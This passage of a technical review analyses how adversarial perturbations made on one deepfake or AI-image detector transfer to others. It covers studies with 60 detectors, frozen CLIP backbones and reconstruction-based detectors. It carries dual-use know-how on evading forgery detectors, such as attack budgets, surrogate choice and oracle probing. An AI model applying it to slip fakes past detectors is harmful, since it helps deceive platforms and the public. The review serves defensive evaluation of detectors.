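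Wang and colleagues also attacked real images, using the StyleGAN detectors. FGSM transferred to the AlexNet detector much less often in this direction, with a loss of 10.0 points compared with 58.9 on fakes. The colour-statistics detector lost 97.6 points on fakes and none on real images, so it labelled nearly every perturbed image "real", even when the attack was meant to make it answer "fake". The perturbation seems to have erased the evidence this detector relies on, rather than transferred as an adversarial example.

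That possibility complicates the DFDC results, because Neekhara and colleagues pooled fake and real videos. If a perturbation made the target label every video "real", the attack would succeed on all the fakes and none of the real videos, and the pooled success rate would be 50%. Four of the EoT rates from Team WM's detectors lie between 46% and 49%. They could reflect moderate transfer in both directions or nearly complete transfer in one, and the published tables don't show which.

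### A comparison with random noise

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Making DeepFakes more spurious*, checked how much ordinary noise harms detection while testing a different kind of attack, a network that repaints a fake to remove the traces detectors rely on. As baselines, they made FGSM and PGD examples on an Xception detector and applied them to five others. Of these, Patch-CNN classifies small patches using shortened versions of Xception, DCTA and F3-Net use the frequency spectrum, and LF and NF use the characteristic noise that a generator leaves behind.

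The table gives the percentage of fakes that each detector still caught.

| Detector | No attack | Random noise | FGSM from Xception | PGD from Xception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xception (surrogate) | 99.9 | 65.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| Patch-CNN | 92.1 | 53.9 | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| DCTA | 90.7 | 51.6 | 33.2 | 25.4 |
| F3-Net | 100.0 | 85.4 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
| LF | 91.6 | 37.1 | 16.0 | 15.6 |
| NF | 71.1 | 42.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

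The five targets lost 65 percentage points on average under PGD and 35 under random noise alone. The noise altered the images more than PGD did, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't isolate the effect of transfer. Still, these detectors were so fragile that much of the loss under PGD may have had nothing to do with the surrogate.

Liu and colleagues also retrained the detectors on images they had blurred, cropped, compressed or made noisy, which gives a cleaner comparison. After retraining, the five targets lost only about 3 points on average to random noise but still lost 43 to PGD. Most of that remaining loss must come from the structure of the perturbation, so the PGD examples did transfer from Xception, even to detectors that work on frequencies or noise. Patch-CNN, the target most closely related to the surrogate, was no longer unusual. It caught 42% of the PGD examples,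 about the same as DCTA and LF.

The perturbation budget in this study is uncertain. Liu and colleagues state it as 0.003, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. They also report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the changes get larger. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so a budget of 0.003 should give a ratio of about 50 decibels. They report 30 decibels, which corresponds to a budget of about 8/255. The results make much more sense if the budget was ordinary than if it was exceptionally small.

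### Attacks on the frequency spectrum

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Frequency Adversarial Attacks for Face Forgery Detection*, found far less transfer with the standard attacks, despite a large budget of 0.1 (about 25/255). They tested detectors based on EfficientNet-B4, ResNet-50 and Xception, using 560 fake frames from FaceForensics++ and 1,000 fake images from DFDC. PGD examples made on one of these three detectors fooled another at most 10.1% of the time.

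A weak attack may explain some of this. With these three detectors, PGD fooled its own surrogate only 60% to 85% of the time, whereas Neekhara and colleagues managed 100% with much smaller changes. An example that doesn't fool the surrogate is unlikely to fool another detector.

Jia and colleagues proposed a hybrid attack that combines a frequency step and an ordinary PGD step in each iteration, alternating which comes first. The frequency step splits the image into blocks, converts each block to frequencies, uses the surrogate's gradient to adjust the strength of the frequency bands, and converts the blocks back into pixels.

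| Surrogate → target | PGD, FaceForensics++ | Hybrid, FaceForensics++ | PGD, DFDC | Hybrid, DFDC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B4 → ResNet-50 | 1.3% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 20.1% |
| EfficientNet-B4 → Xception | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 → EfficientNet-B4 | 3.9% | 41.4% | 0.0% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-50 → Xception | 2.3% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 24.1% |
| Xception → EfficientNet-B4 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
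| Xception → ResNet-50 | 7.7% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 14.3% |

The hybrid attack made a large difference with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and very little with Xception. Larger changes to the images don't explain the gain, because the hybrid examples stayed closer to the originals than the PGD examples did. Frequency changes alone don't explain it either. On FaceForensics++, attacks from ResNet-50 fooled Xception 15.9% of the time when they altered only frequencies, 12.1% when they added PGD and frequency perturbations together, and 49.6% when they alternated between the two. Jia and colleagues suggest that PGD alone overfits the surrogate and that the frequency attack alone gets stuck, but they didn't test this by measuring gradients.

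Their results also include transfer that was much stronger in one direction than the other. On FaceForensics++, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled Xception about six times as often as those made on Xception fooled ResNet-50. Between F3-Net and LRL, two detectors that use frequency information, the hybrid attack succeeded 36.2% of the time from F3-Net to LRL and 0.5% in the other direction. The corresponding rates for PGD were 28.7% and 0.0%.

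Using several surrogates at once didn't reliably help. Jia and colleagues combined EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50 to attack Xception and reached 38.2% on FaceForensics++, which is worse than the 49.6% for ResNet-50 alone. They present the result as a big improvement because they give the ResNet-50 figure as 8.5%, which is the rate from Xception to ResNet-50. Combining EfficientNet-B4 and Xception against ResNet-50 did help, raising the rate from 22.7% for the better of the two to 29.8%. Wang and colleagues had similarly mixed results with groups of three surrogates. The theoretical case for averaging assumes that every surrogate shares something useful with the target, and a poor surrogate may dilute a good one.

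### Why these tests can't identify the cause

Xception was a surrogate in three of these studies. With plain iterative attacks, examples made on it succeeded 12% to 13% of the time against the other DFDC detectors and 0% to 10% of the time in Jia and colleagues' tests, but they lowered the performance of Liu and colleagues' undefended detectors by 65 points. Liu and colleagues trained all their detectors on the same images and gave them identical crops, which probably made transfer easier. But their detectors were also very sensitive to noise, and the fakes, attack settings and measure of success also differed between studies. Any of these could account for much of the gap.

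The comparison is not much cleaner within the DFDC study. The four detectors form six pairs. Only one pair shares a backbone, and those two detectors come from different teams and use different face finders and training procedures. Team WM's two detectors are the only pair that shares a face finder. Neekhara and colleagues list only the backbone as a difference between them, but don't say that everything else, such as the training, was the same. Testing more competition entries wouldn't necessarily help, since each team chooses its backbone, cropping and training data together.

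The DFDC study shows that adversarial examples can transfer between complete, separately built systems, and that the transfer can be nearly total. Examples made with EoT on NTech Lab's detector fooled Seferbekov's 99% of the time, even though the two teams used different face finders. But the study offers little guidance to an operator deciding whether to change the backbone, the training data or the cropping. That requires a set of detectors in which one factor can change while the others stay fixed, which is how Mamede and colleagues designed their set of 60.

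## A controlled experiment with 60 detectors

Mamede and colleagues built 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three of the backbones, Xception, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet34, are convolutional networks. The other three, Swin-T, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-S, are transformers. The pretraining is either on ImageNet or on face recognition, where the network learns to tell thousands of people apart. Each training set contains either one of the four kinds of fakes in DF40 (swaps, reenactment, whole-face synthesis or editing) or all four together.

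The team kept most other factors the same, training all the detectors on the same real images with the same blurring, colour changes and JPEG compression. The ImageNet-pretrained Xception detectors take images of 256×256 pixels, and the rest take 224×224. Because every detector starts from the same prepared images, the experiment can't show how much different face-finding methods or crops would reduce transfer.

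The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate than the effects of the other two choices, because detectors with the same pretraining also tend to have more similar training settings. The team searched for good settings for the face-recognition detectors, and all six backbones ended up with the AdamW optimiser. Five of the six ImageNet backbones used Adam instead, and the learning rates mostly differed too. Any effect of these settings therefore shows up in the results as an effect of pretraining.

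The team took 2,000 fake images, split evenly among the four kinds of forgery and covering 36 methods. They perturbed each image against each of the 60 detectors with two attacks, within a budget of 8/255, and ran the resulting 240,000 images through every detector. Each detector can serve as the surrogate for the other 59, which gives 3,540 ordered pairs per attack.

### AutoAttack and CW-EOT

One of the attacks is AutoAttack, which *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed as a standard test for defences. Researchers had been overestimating their own defences because they tested them with badly tuned versions of PGD. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses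 the decision boundary, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and all but two had lower accuracy under attack than their original papers had reported. Mamede and colleagues left out one of the PGD versions because its loss requires at least three classes and a forgery detector has two.

AutoAttack is good at establishing whether one particular network has a weakness. Nothing in it favours perturbations that would also work on another network.

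CW-EOT is the EoT attack whose formula appeared earlier, with a loss adapted from an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Each of its 100 steps averages over ten random versions of the image, rotated by up to 3 degrees and shifted and rescaled by up to 3%. If the surrogate's threshold is 0.5, the attack's target score is about 0.27.

Even on the most resistant surrogate, AutoAttack succeeded 89.7% of the time and CW-EOT 99%. Weak attacks therefore can't explain poor transfer here, though they might in Jia and colleagues' tests.

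Averaged over all pairs, AutoAttack fooled the target 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%, a gap of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 15.2). This agrees with the DFDC study, where EoT improved transfer for every pair. But the two attacks differ in loss, optimisation method and safety margin as well as in the transformations, and any of these could have contributed to the gap.

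### Matched comparisons

To measure the effect of a factor such as a shared backbone, Mamede and colleagues compare pairs of detectors that are alike in everything else. If they simply compared the average for all pairs that share a backbone with the average for all pairs that don't, the result might reflect other differences between the two sets.

Take surrogates pretrained on ImageNet and trained on face swaps, and targets pretrained on face recognition and trained on reenactment. There are six of each, one per backbone, so they form 36 pairs. Xception attacking Xception is one of the six pairs that share a backbone. Xception attacking Swin-T is one of the 30 that don't. The surrogates' pretraining and training fakes are the same in all 36 pairs, and so are the targets', so neither can explain a difference between the two averages. If the six pairs averaged 20% and the other 30 averaged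 5%, sharing a backbone would be worth 15 percentage points in this group. (These two rates are made up for illustration.)

In ten of the 100 groups, the surrogates and targets have the same pretraining and the same training fakes, so a pair with the same backbone would be a detector attacking itself. The team dropped those ten and averaged the difference over the other 90.

They treated the other factors in the same way. To measure the effect of pretraining, for example, they held both backbones and both training sets fixed. When comparing architecture families, they left out pairs with the same backbone, to measure only the benefit of both networks being convolutional or both being transformers. For training data, they left out detectors trained on all four kinds of fakes, because those detectors' data overlap with every other detector's.

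The 3,540 pairs are not independent observations, because each detector appears in 118 of them. To get realistic confidence intervals, the team removed one detector at a time, with all its pairs, and recalculated each effect. They also corrected for having run 19 significance tests.

### The effect of each shared factor

The table gives the increase in ASR, in percentage points, when surrogate and target share a factor. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses.

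| Shared factor | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backbone | 22.34 (18.88 to 25.80) | 13.48 (9.71 to 17.25) |
| Pretraining | 9.39 (7.58 to 11.20) | 21.25 (16.42 to 26.09) |
| Architecture family | 3.73 (1.70 to 5.77) | 7.12 (4.35 to 9.88) |
| Training data | 3.19 (1.68 to 4.70) | 19.03 (14.60 to 23.46) |

All eight effects remain significant after correction. Under AutoAttack, the backbone has by far the largest effect. Under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data both have larger effects than the backbone, but they are too close to each other to rank. In direct tests of the changes between attacks, the backbone effect is 8.9 points smaller under CW-EOT, the pretraining effect 11.9 points larger and the training-data effect 15.8 points larger, and all three changes are significant. Only the change for architecture family could easily be due to chance. Removing any one backbone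 or training set from the analysis does not alter the main pattern.

The backbone effect was smaller with CW-EOT than with AutoAttack mainly because CW-EOT transferred better between detectors with different backbones, succeeding about 18% of the time compared with about 4%. It also transferred slightly better between detectors with the same backbone, at about 30% compared with about 26%. These rates are calculated from the published averages.

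This is roughly what the theory of EoT predicts. The fine patterns that averaging removes are probably those most closely tied to how a particular backbone samples the image. The broader patterns that remain may disturb traces that detectors with quite different backbones have learned from the same data. Mamede and colleagues also suggest that the two attacks exploit different similarities between detectors. Rerunning CW-EOT without the transformations would show whether they changed the order.

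#### Same design or same starting weights?

Attacks seem to transfer much better between detectors with the same backbone if both also started from the same pretrained weights. With AutoAttack, attacks between detectors with different pretraining succeeded only 2% of the time in one direction and 3% in the other. Even if all those successes came from pairs with the same backbone, the success rate for pairs with the same backbone but different pretraining could average at most about 18%. The average for all same-backbone pairs was 26%, so those that also share their pretraining must average at least 35%. An attacker who knows only that the target is an Xception network therefore gains much less than one who also knows which pretrained Xception the defender started from.

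A study of everyday images gives some idea of how useful starting weights are to an attacker compared with other knowledge of the target. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) trained 352 classifiers from 21 publicly available pretrained backbones and tested transfer between classifiers that had started from the same backbone. On average, having only the pretrained weights was at least as useful to an attacker as knowing everything about how the target had been trained except the weights.

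Arakelyan and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred much less when the target's developer had retrained the whole network than when the developer had frozen the backbone and trained only new final layers. Mamede and colleagues retrained every weight in all 60 detectors, so they found their pretraining effect in the setting that is harder for an attacker.

#### Pretraining without shared weights

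Inherited weights can explain only part of the pretraining effect, though. In 750 of the 870 matched comparisons used to measure it, the surrogate and target had different backbones, so they shared no weights. With CW-EOT, those 750 comparisons must account for more than half of the effect, because the other 120 are too few to produce it even at the highest rates the averages allow.

Such pairs do share the images and task on which they were pretrained. Zhang, Sang and colleagues found in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (2021) that networks keep non-robust features from ImageNet after retraining for another task. If backbones pretrained on ImageNet learn similar non-robust features, and those pretrained on face recognition learn a different set, a perturbation should transfer better within each group. Similar training settings within each group may also contribute.

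Pretraining looks like the most promising factor for an operator to vary, since it ranks first or second under both attacks. With CW-EOT, pairs with matching pretraining averaged 27% for ImageNet and 33% for face recognition. Pairs with different pretraining averaged 12% when the surrogate was pretrained on face recognition and 6% when it was pretrained on ImageNet. But detectors with face-recognition pretraining, the less usual choice, performed worse on mixed forgeries, with a mean AUC of 0.688 compared with 0.817 for the ImageNet detectors. The benefit also disappears if attackers find out about the choice and pretrain their surrogates the same way.

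#### A likely bias in the training-data effect

The training-data figure of 19.03 points for CW-EOT is probably too high, because the attack barely alters some fakes that the surrogate misses. A detector trained only on edited faces catches nearly all edited faces but misses many face swaps. If the surrogate is such a detector and already labels a swap real with some confidence, the CW-EOT loss is zero from the start and there is no gradient to follow. The swap then reaches the target essentially unchanged, and a target trained on swaps will still catch it.

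The ASR formula counts this as a failed transfer because it excludes fakes that the target missed but not fakes that the surrogate missed. Such failures will be more common when the two detectors were trained on different kinds of fakes, which is the comparison being made. The group averages fit this suspicion. With CW-EOT, transfer between detectors trained on all kinds of fakes and those trained only on face editing was 13% to 14%, compared with 24% to 34% for the other three kinds, even though the training data overlap in every case. Counting only fakes that both detectors caught would show how much of the effect remains.

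### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

Earlier studies found many pairs in which transfer was much stronger in one direction. In the supplement to the 60-detector study, Mamede and colleagues tested whether these differences follow a general rule. For each of the 900 pairs of one transformer and one convolutional network, they took the ASR for transfer from the transformer to the convolutional network and subtracted the ASR for the opposite direction.

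With AutoAttack, transformers were worse surrogates by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.5), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. With CW-EOT, transformers were 0.9 points better, with an interval from 7.3 points worse to 9.1 better. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either family, but a real difference of several points could still exist.

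Two other comparisons were also inconclusive. With CW-EOT, face-recognition surrogates attacking ImageNet targets did 6.0 points better than the reverse, but the interval includes zero. The estimated difference between detectors trained on all four kinds of fakes and those trained on one was 0.8 points, but the interval, from −14.9 to 16.5, is too wide to be of much use.

Subtracting one direction from the other can also hide a difference between surrogates. If detectors trained on all four kinds of fakes were both better surrogates and easier targets, the two effects would cancel and the test would find no difference. But an attacker has a fixed target and only wants to know which surrogate works best against it, which would require comparing different surrogates against the same targets.

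*Defense That Attacks* compares adversarial examples from normally and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Its benchmark uses eight surrogates and 16 targets, with convolutional networks and transformers in both groups, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Normally trained targets classified 32.9% of images correctly when the examples came from normally trained surrogates, and 26.6% when they came from adversarially trained ones. For adversarially trained targets, the figures were 48.1% and 13.2%. Adversarially trained surrogates therefore produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target. Mamede and colleagues included no adversarially trained detectors, so their results don't rule out a type of surrogate that is generally better for attacking forgery detectors.

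### How weak surrogates add up

The average ASRs of 7.21% and 19.52% are for an attacker who picks one surrogate at random. Mamede and colleagues also calculated the ASR for what they call an oracle, an attacker who can use whichever surrogate works for each fake. The oracle succeeds on a fake if at least one eligible surrogate produced a version that fooled the target.

Here is a small example with four surrogates and five fakes, all of which the target caught before the attack:

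| Surrogate | Fake 1 | Fake 2 | Fake 3 | Fake 4 | Fake 5 | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | fooled | caught | caught | caught | caught | 20% |
| B | caught | fooled | caught | caught | caught | 20% |
| C | caught | caught | caught | fooled | caught | 20% |
| D | fooled | caught | caught | caught | caught | 20% |
| Oracle | fooled | fooled | caught | fooled | caught | 60% |

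No surrogate succeeds on more than 20% of the fakes, but the oracle reaches 60%. Surrogate D doesn't raise the oracle's rate because it succeeds on the same fake as A. If all four surrogates had succeeded on the same fake, the oracle would also have reached only 20%.

Mamede and colleagues used two versions of the oracle. The self-excluding oracle can use any of the 59 other detectors as surrogates. The strict oracle excludes surrogates that have the target's backbone or were trained on every kind of fake the target was trained on. That leaves 30 surrogates for a target trained on one kind of fake and 40 for a target trained on all four. The figures below are averages over the 60 targets.

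| | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average surrogate | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Self-excluding oracle | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |
| Strict oracle | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |

With both attacks available, the self-excluding oracle reached at least 63% on every target. This is a good reason not to call a detector robust just because attacks from one surrogate, or even from the average surrogate, failed to fool it.

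CW-EOT's average surrogate succeeds nearly three times as often as AutoAttack's (19.52% versus 7.21%), but its self-excluding oracle is slightly lower. If each of 59 surrogates succeeded independently at the average rate on every fake, at least one would succeed 98.8% of the time with AutoAttack and practically 100% of the time with CW-EOT. The measured oracle rates are lower than both figures, so the surrogates' successes must overlap, and they must overlap more for CW-EOT. Attacks on some fakes probably succeed with many surrogates, while attacks on others fail with nearly all of them.

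The strict rules reduce AutoAttack's oracle from 92% to 30%, as expected for an attack that depends so heavily on a shared backbone. But they also remove about half of the surrogates, which gives the attack fewer chances to succeed. A comparison with 30 surrogates drawn at random from the 59 would separate these two explanations.

#### Choosing after the answer

The oracle uses the target's verdicts to pick the best version of each fake, so its figures are upper bounds on what an attacker with these surrogates and attacks could achieve. An attacker who sees the verdicts and can keep trying freely could reach these bounds, though this could take up to 118 submissions of a single fake (59 surrogates and two attacks), or 60 to 80 under the strict rules. Mamede and colleagues have this attacker in mind when they conclude that secrecy is not enough against attackers who can probe the target.

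An attacker with one attempt has to guess which version will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that this is practically impossible. They trained 102 image classifiers with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, then used two as surrogates and 100 as targets. They made 10,000 adversarial examples on each surrogate with identical attack settings and checked whether matching examples had the same result on the targets. The results agreed in 80% of cases, mostly because both examples had failed. When they excluded examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

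So an attacker learns rather little from testing an example on a private copy of the target, even when the copy is about as good as possible without the actual weights. However, Katzir and Elovici's attack places its examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where small differences between networks matter most. Examples that cross the boundary by a margin, as CW-EOT's do, may transfer more predictably.

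They conclude that transfer poses little threat if a failed attempt has serious consequences, as it does for someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport. The argument is weaker for forgeries posted online, because a person with a hundred throwaway accounts loses little when a platform rejects one.

An attacker can compute one perturbation on several surrogates together without any feedback, and *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) confirms experimentally that this generally works better when the surrogates are more diverse. Mamede and colleagues made each example on only one surrogate, so their results don't show how well such a combined attack would do. Jia and colleagues had mixed results with groups of surrogates, so it may not come close to the oracle.

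#### How strict is the strict oracle?

Half of the surrogates in each strict pool have the same pretraining as the target. Under CW-EOT, pretraining has the largest effect of the four factors, so this match raises the strict figure of 62.59% a good deal. For the 12 targets trained on all four kinds of fakes, the pool also includes surrogates trained on one of those kinds, which means they share part of the target's training data. Mamede and colleagues allow this overlap on purpose, because a real defender might mix public data with private data.

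All 60 detectors also learned from the same real images and with the same augmentation. A surrogate built to attack a company's detector would probably share neither with its target. The strict oracle is therefore an upper bound for surrogates that are still fairly similar to the target, and 64.48% doesn't measure the risk to a detector the attacker knows nothing about. The team released the perturbed images and the results for every pair, so anyone could calculate a version of the oracle that also excludes shared pretraining.

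### Weak detectors and single training runs

Many of the 60 detectors are not very good. Their mean AUC was 0.753 on a mixture of all four kinds of forgery and 0.626 on fakes based on Celeb-DF. The worst, a face-recognition ViT-B/16 trained on swaps, scored 0.51 on the mixture, which is hardly better than guessing.

Much of this difficulty comes from training on one kind of fake and testing on four. The single-kind detectors averaged 0.931 on the kind they were trained on. Other recent detectors have the same difficulty. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Xception on single kinds of DF40 forgeries and tested it on all four. Its average AUC was 0.92 after training on swaps, 0.90 after whole-face synthesis and 0.73 after reenactment. The ImageNet-pretrained Xception detectors in the 60-detector study scored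 0.88, 0.83 and 0.88 respectively on that study's mixture. The comparison is rough because the two tests pool the forgeries differently, but it suggests that the ImageNet half of the set is fairly ordinary; the face-recognition half is weaker.

Weak detectors could distort the transfer rates. A poor detector may have caught many fakes by only a small margin, so almost any disturbance would make it misclassify them. Mamede and colleagues don't report a test with random noise, which would settle whether this happened. The AutoAttack results are partial evidence against it. AutoAttack's perturbations had the same budget, yet they succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time between detectors with different pretraining. Detectors that failed under any change of up to 8/255 would have failed more often. The broader patterns from CW-EOT might still do more general damage than AutoAttack's.

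Adversarial examples also transferred between the strongest detectors. The detectors trained on all four kinds of fakes had the highest AUCs on the mixture, from 0.86 to 0.96 with ImageNet pretraining and from 0.71 to 0.90 with face recognition pretraining, and they are the closest to what an operator would use. CW-EOT examples made against one of these detectors fooled another 37% of the time, a higher rate than within any group trained on a single kind of fake.

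The team trained each of the 60 configurations once, with the same random seed. Katzir and Elovici's experiment shows that results can depend heavily on the random starting weights, so a second run might give quite different results for a particular pair of detectors. The averages are more reliable because each of the four effects combines 90 to 870 matched comparisons, and the confidence intervals allow for the influence of any single detector.

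The shared seed could still have inflated the backbone effect a little. Detectors with the same backbone have final classification layers of the same size, so with the same seed they may have started training from the same random values in that layer. Detectors that two companies built separately on the same backbone would not share those values. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would show whether this matters. It would also make the results for individual pairs reliable enough to help choose between, say, Xception and Swin-T for a specific detector.

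## Experiments with shared backbones and different detection principles

In the 60-detector experiment, shared pretraining raised transfer under CW-EOT by an average of 21.25 percentage points, even though Mamede and colleagues had retrained every backbone on forgeries. Developers of many newer detectors instead freeze a large public backbone and train only a small classifier, called the head, on its features. This takes little compute, and the resulting detectors are often better at detecting forgeries from unfamiliar generators, but anyone can download the backbone they use.

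The surrogate and target may share a backbone, or they may rely on entirely different evidence of forgery. Most experiments on either case used AI-generated images in general, and only two of those below tested faces specifically.

### Attacks that need only the backbone

In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker only the target's frozen backbone. They used images of all kinds, not just faces, and built detectors on three vision transformers. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, Swin on labelled images, and DINOv2 on unlabelled images.

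A frozen backbone makes the attacker's problem much easier. If F is the backbone and h the head, the detector's score for an image x is h(F(x)), and by the chain rule its gradient is

gradient of the score = J(x)ᵀ ∇h,

where J(x) records how each feature changes with each pixel value and ∇h records how the score changes with each feature. An attacker who has F can compute J(x) exactly. Only ∇h is missing, and any labelled collection of real and fake images gives a rough idea of it.

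Musso and colleagues train a substitute head to place real images near CLIP's encoding of the sentence "The image is real" and fakes near its encoding of "The image is fake". PGD then perturbs an image, within a budget of 8/255, to move it from one encoding towards the other. The test set contains 9,000 synthetic images from nine generators and 1,000 photographs. The attack success rate (ASR) counts only images that the target detector classified correctly before the attack.

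| What the attacker uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full access to the target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Backbone and substitute head | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Backbone and one trained layer, no text | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Backbone only, nothing trained | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The last row shows an attack that Arakelyan and colleagues designed for everyday images. It pushes the features away from their original values in any direction, and many directions have little to do with whether an image is fake. An attacker can find the right direction by training a head, so hiding the target's own head protects it very little.

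DINOv2 looks more robust, but the full-access attack ran for only 14 steps and failed on 38% of images, a high rate for a network with no defences. A stronger attack, such as AutoAttack, might well succeed on more than 62% of images.

Musso and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less about how the CLIP detector had been trained. The ASR stayed above 0.98 whether the target's head had one, two or three layers, and it was 0.985 when the attacker had only 100 real and 100 fake images for training. The ASR fell to 0.85 when the substitute head was trained on different photographs and fakes from a different generator, and to 0.70 when the attacker also didn't know the target's data augmentation.

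All these targets had frozen backbones. Musso and colleagues left tests of fully retrained targets for future work, and Arakelyan and colleagues' results suggest that the attack would be weaker against them.

#### The same weakness in face detectors

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, attacked six published detectors, five of which use the same CLIP backbone, ViT-L/14. Their attack, which requires no training, uses CLIP's text encoder to turn descriptions of authentic and manipulated pictures into features. It then moves the attacked image's features towards those for authentic pictures and away from those for manipulated ones.

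Two of the detectors, Effort and Forensics Adapter, were tested on seven datasets of face forgeries. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Effort's accuracy on fakes fell from 90.8% to 9.4% and Forensics Adapter's from 62.5% to 5.6%. Both lost about 90% of their original accuracy on fakes. Halving the budget to 4/255 made almost no difference.

Effort's accuracy on real images rose from 67.2% to 95.5% when Li and colleagues perturbed those images too. The attack makes Effort label nearly every image as real, rather than reversing its labels.

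General fragility can't explain this result. When Li and colleagues pushed the features away from their starting point in no particular direction, Effort still caught 91.4% of the fakes.

### When the surrogate has a different backbone

Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker guesses the wrong backbone. In Musso and colleagues' tests, perturbations made on CLIP fooled the Swin detector about 56% of the time, and those made on Swin fooled the CLIP detector at a similar rate. Perturbations made on either of these fooled the DINOv2 detector only 8% to 10% of the time. Perturbations made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28% of the time.

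Musso and colleagues suggest that CLIP and Swin have similar pretraining objectives, but they describe those objectives as quite different when explaining why DINOv2 resists attacks. They don't test either explanation.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a sharper divide among seven general detectors of AI-generated images. They used a larger budget, 16/255, perturbed both real and fake images, and measured each target's loss of AUC as a percentage of its original value. A loss of 100% means that every fake scores below every real image, so the figures aren't ASRs.

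| Surrogate → target | Share of AUC lost |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP-based → another CLIP-based | 78% to 95% |
| CLIP-based → ResNet-50 | 4% to 6% |
| ResNet-50 → the other ResNet-50 | 93% to 99% |
| ResNet-50 → CLIP-based | 2% to 41% |

The ResNet-50 rows cover two closely related detectors. Only one CLIP-based detector lost more than 10% to attacks transferred from them, and it is the one that also uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers. Perhaps those layers keep more of the fine detail that a ResNet-50 relies on.

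*Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of general images, found poor transfer between convolutional and CLIP-based detectors and also attributed it to fine detail. Perturbations made on convolutional detectors consisted mostly of medium and high frequencies, while those made on CLIP-based detectors were concentrated at medium and low ones. When De Rosa and colleagues removed the high frequencies from ordinary images, a CLIP-based detector reached its best performance with a narrower range of frequencies than a convolutional detector needed to do equally well. If two detectors depend on different frequencies, their gradients will have little in common.

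The two studies give conflicting evidence about which architectural similarities matter for transfer. De Rosa and colleagues found good transfer between convolutional detectors that skip the usual shrinking of the image in the first layer, even when one was a ResNet-50 and the other a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design. Perturbations from these detectors transferred poorly to an ordinary ResNet-50. Eddoubi and colleagues, however, found nearly complete transfer in both directions between two ResNet-50 detectors, only one of which skips this step. The studies used different attack settings and training images, so the importance of the first layer remains unclear.

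#### Many surrogates against an outsider

Eddoubi and colleagues also computed perturbations on all seven detectors together and tested them on detectors outside the group. At 16/255, these perturbations reduced the outside detectors' AUC by 12.6% to 81.1%. Random noise reduced the AUC of the original seven by an average of 9.8% to 15.9%, depending on the perturbation budget, so the smallest reductions among the outside detectors may have little to do with transfer.

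The AUC of Effort, which wasn't one of the surrogates, fell from 0.70 to 0.56. That is a modest loss considering that three of the seven surrogates use CLIP, like Effort. Li and colleagues reduced Effort's performance far more with half the budget, but their perturbation only had to work on CLIP, while Eddoubi and colleagues' had to work on seven detectors at once. The two studies also tested versions of Effort trained on different data, so their results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that concentrating on the right backbone works better than including it in a group of surrogates.

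### Detectors based on reconstruction error

Some detectors pass an image through an image generator, or part of one, and measure how well the output matches the input, rather than looking for traces in the image directly. A generator usually reproduces its own images more accurately than it reproduces photographs, so a small error suggests a fake.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on general images from ImageNet and from the generators ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and VQDM.

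- **DIRE** runs the image through a full diffusion process, which turns it into noise and back, and trains a classifier on the differences between the pixels.
- **LaRE²** adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well the generator predicts that noise. It also trains a classifier.
- **AEROBLADE** only compresses and decompresses the image, then compares the resulting error with a threshold.

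With full access and a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of all three to almost zero. Jiang and colleagues then tested transfer between methods. The table gives the target's accuracy, averaged over all 16 combinations of the generators used to train the surrogate and the target, with the spread after the ± sign. The test images were half real and half fake, and the attack perturbed both.

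| Surrogate | DIRE as target | LaRE² as target | AEROBLADE as target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DIRE | – | 50.39 ± 0.71% | 50.00 ± 0.00% |
| LaRE² | 52.04 ± 4.30% | – | 50.00 ± 0.00% |
| AEROBLADE | 49.27 ± 1.16% | 49.93 ± 0.18% | – |

#### What an accuracy of exactly 50% means

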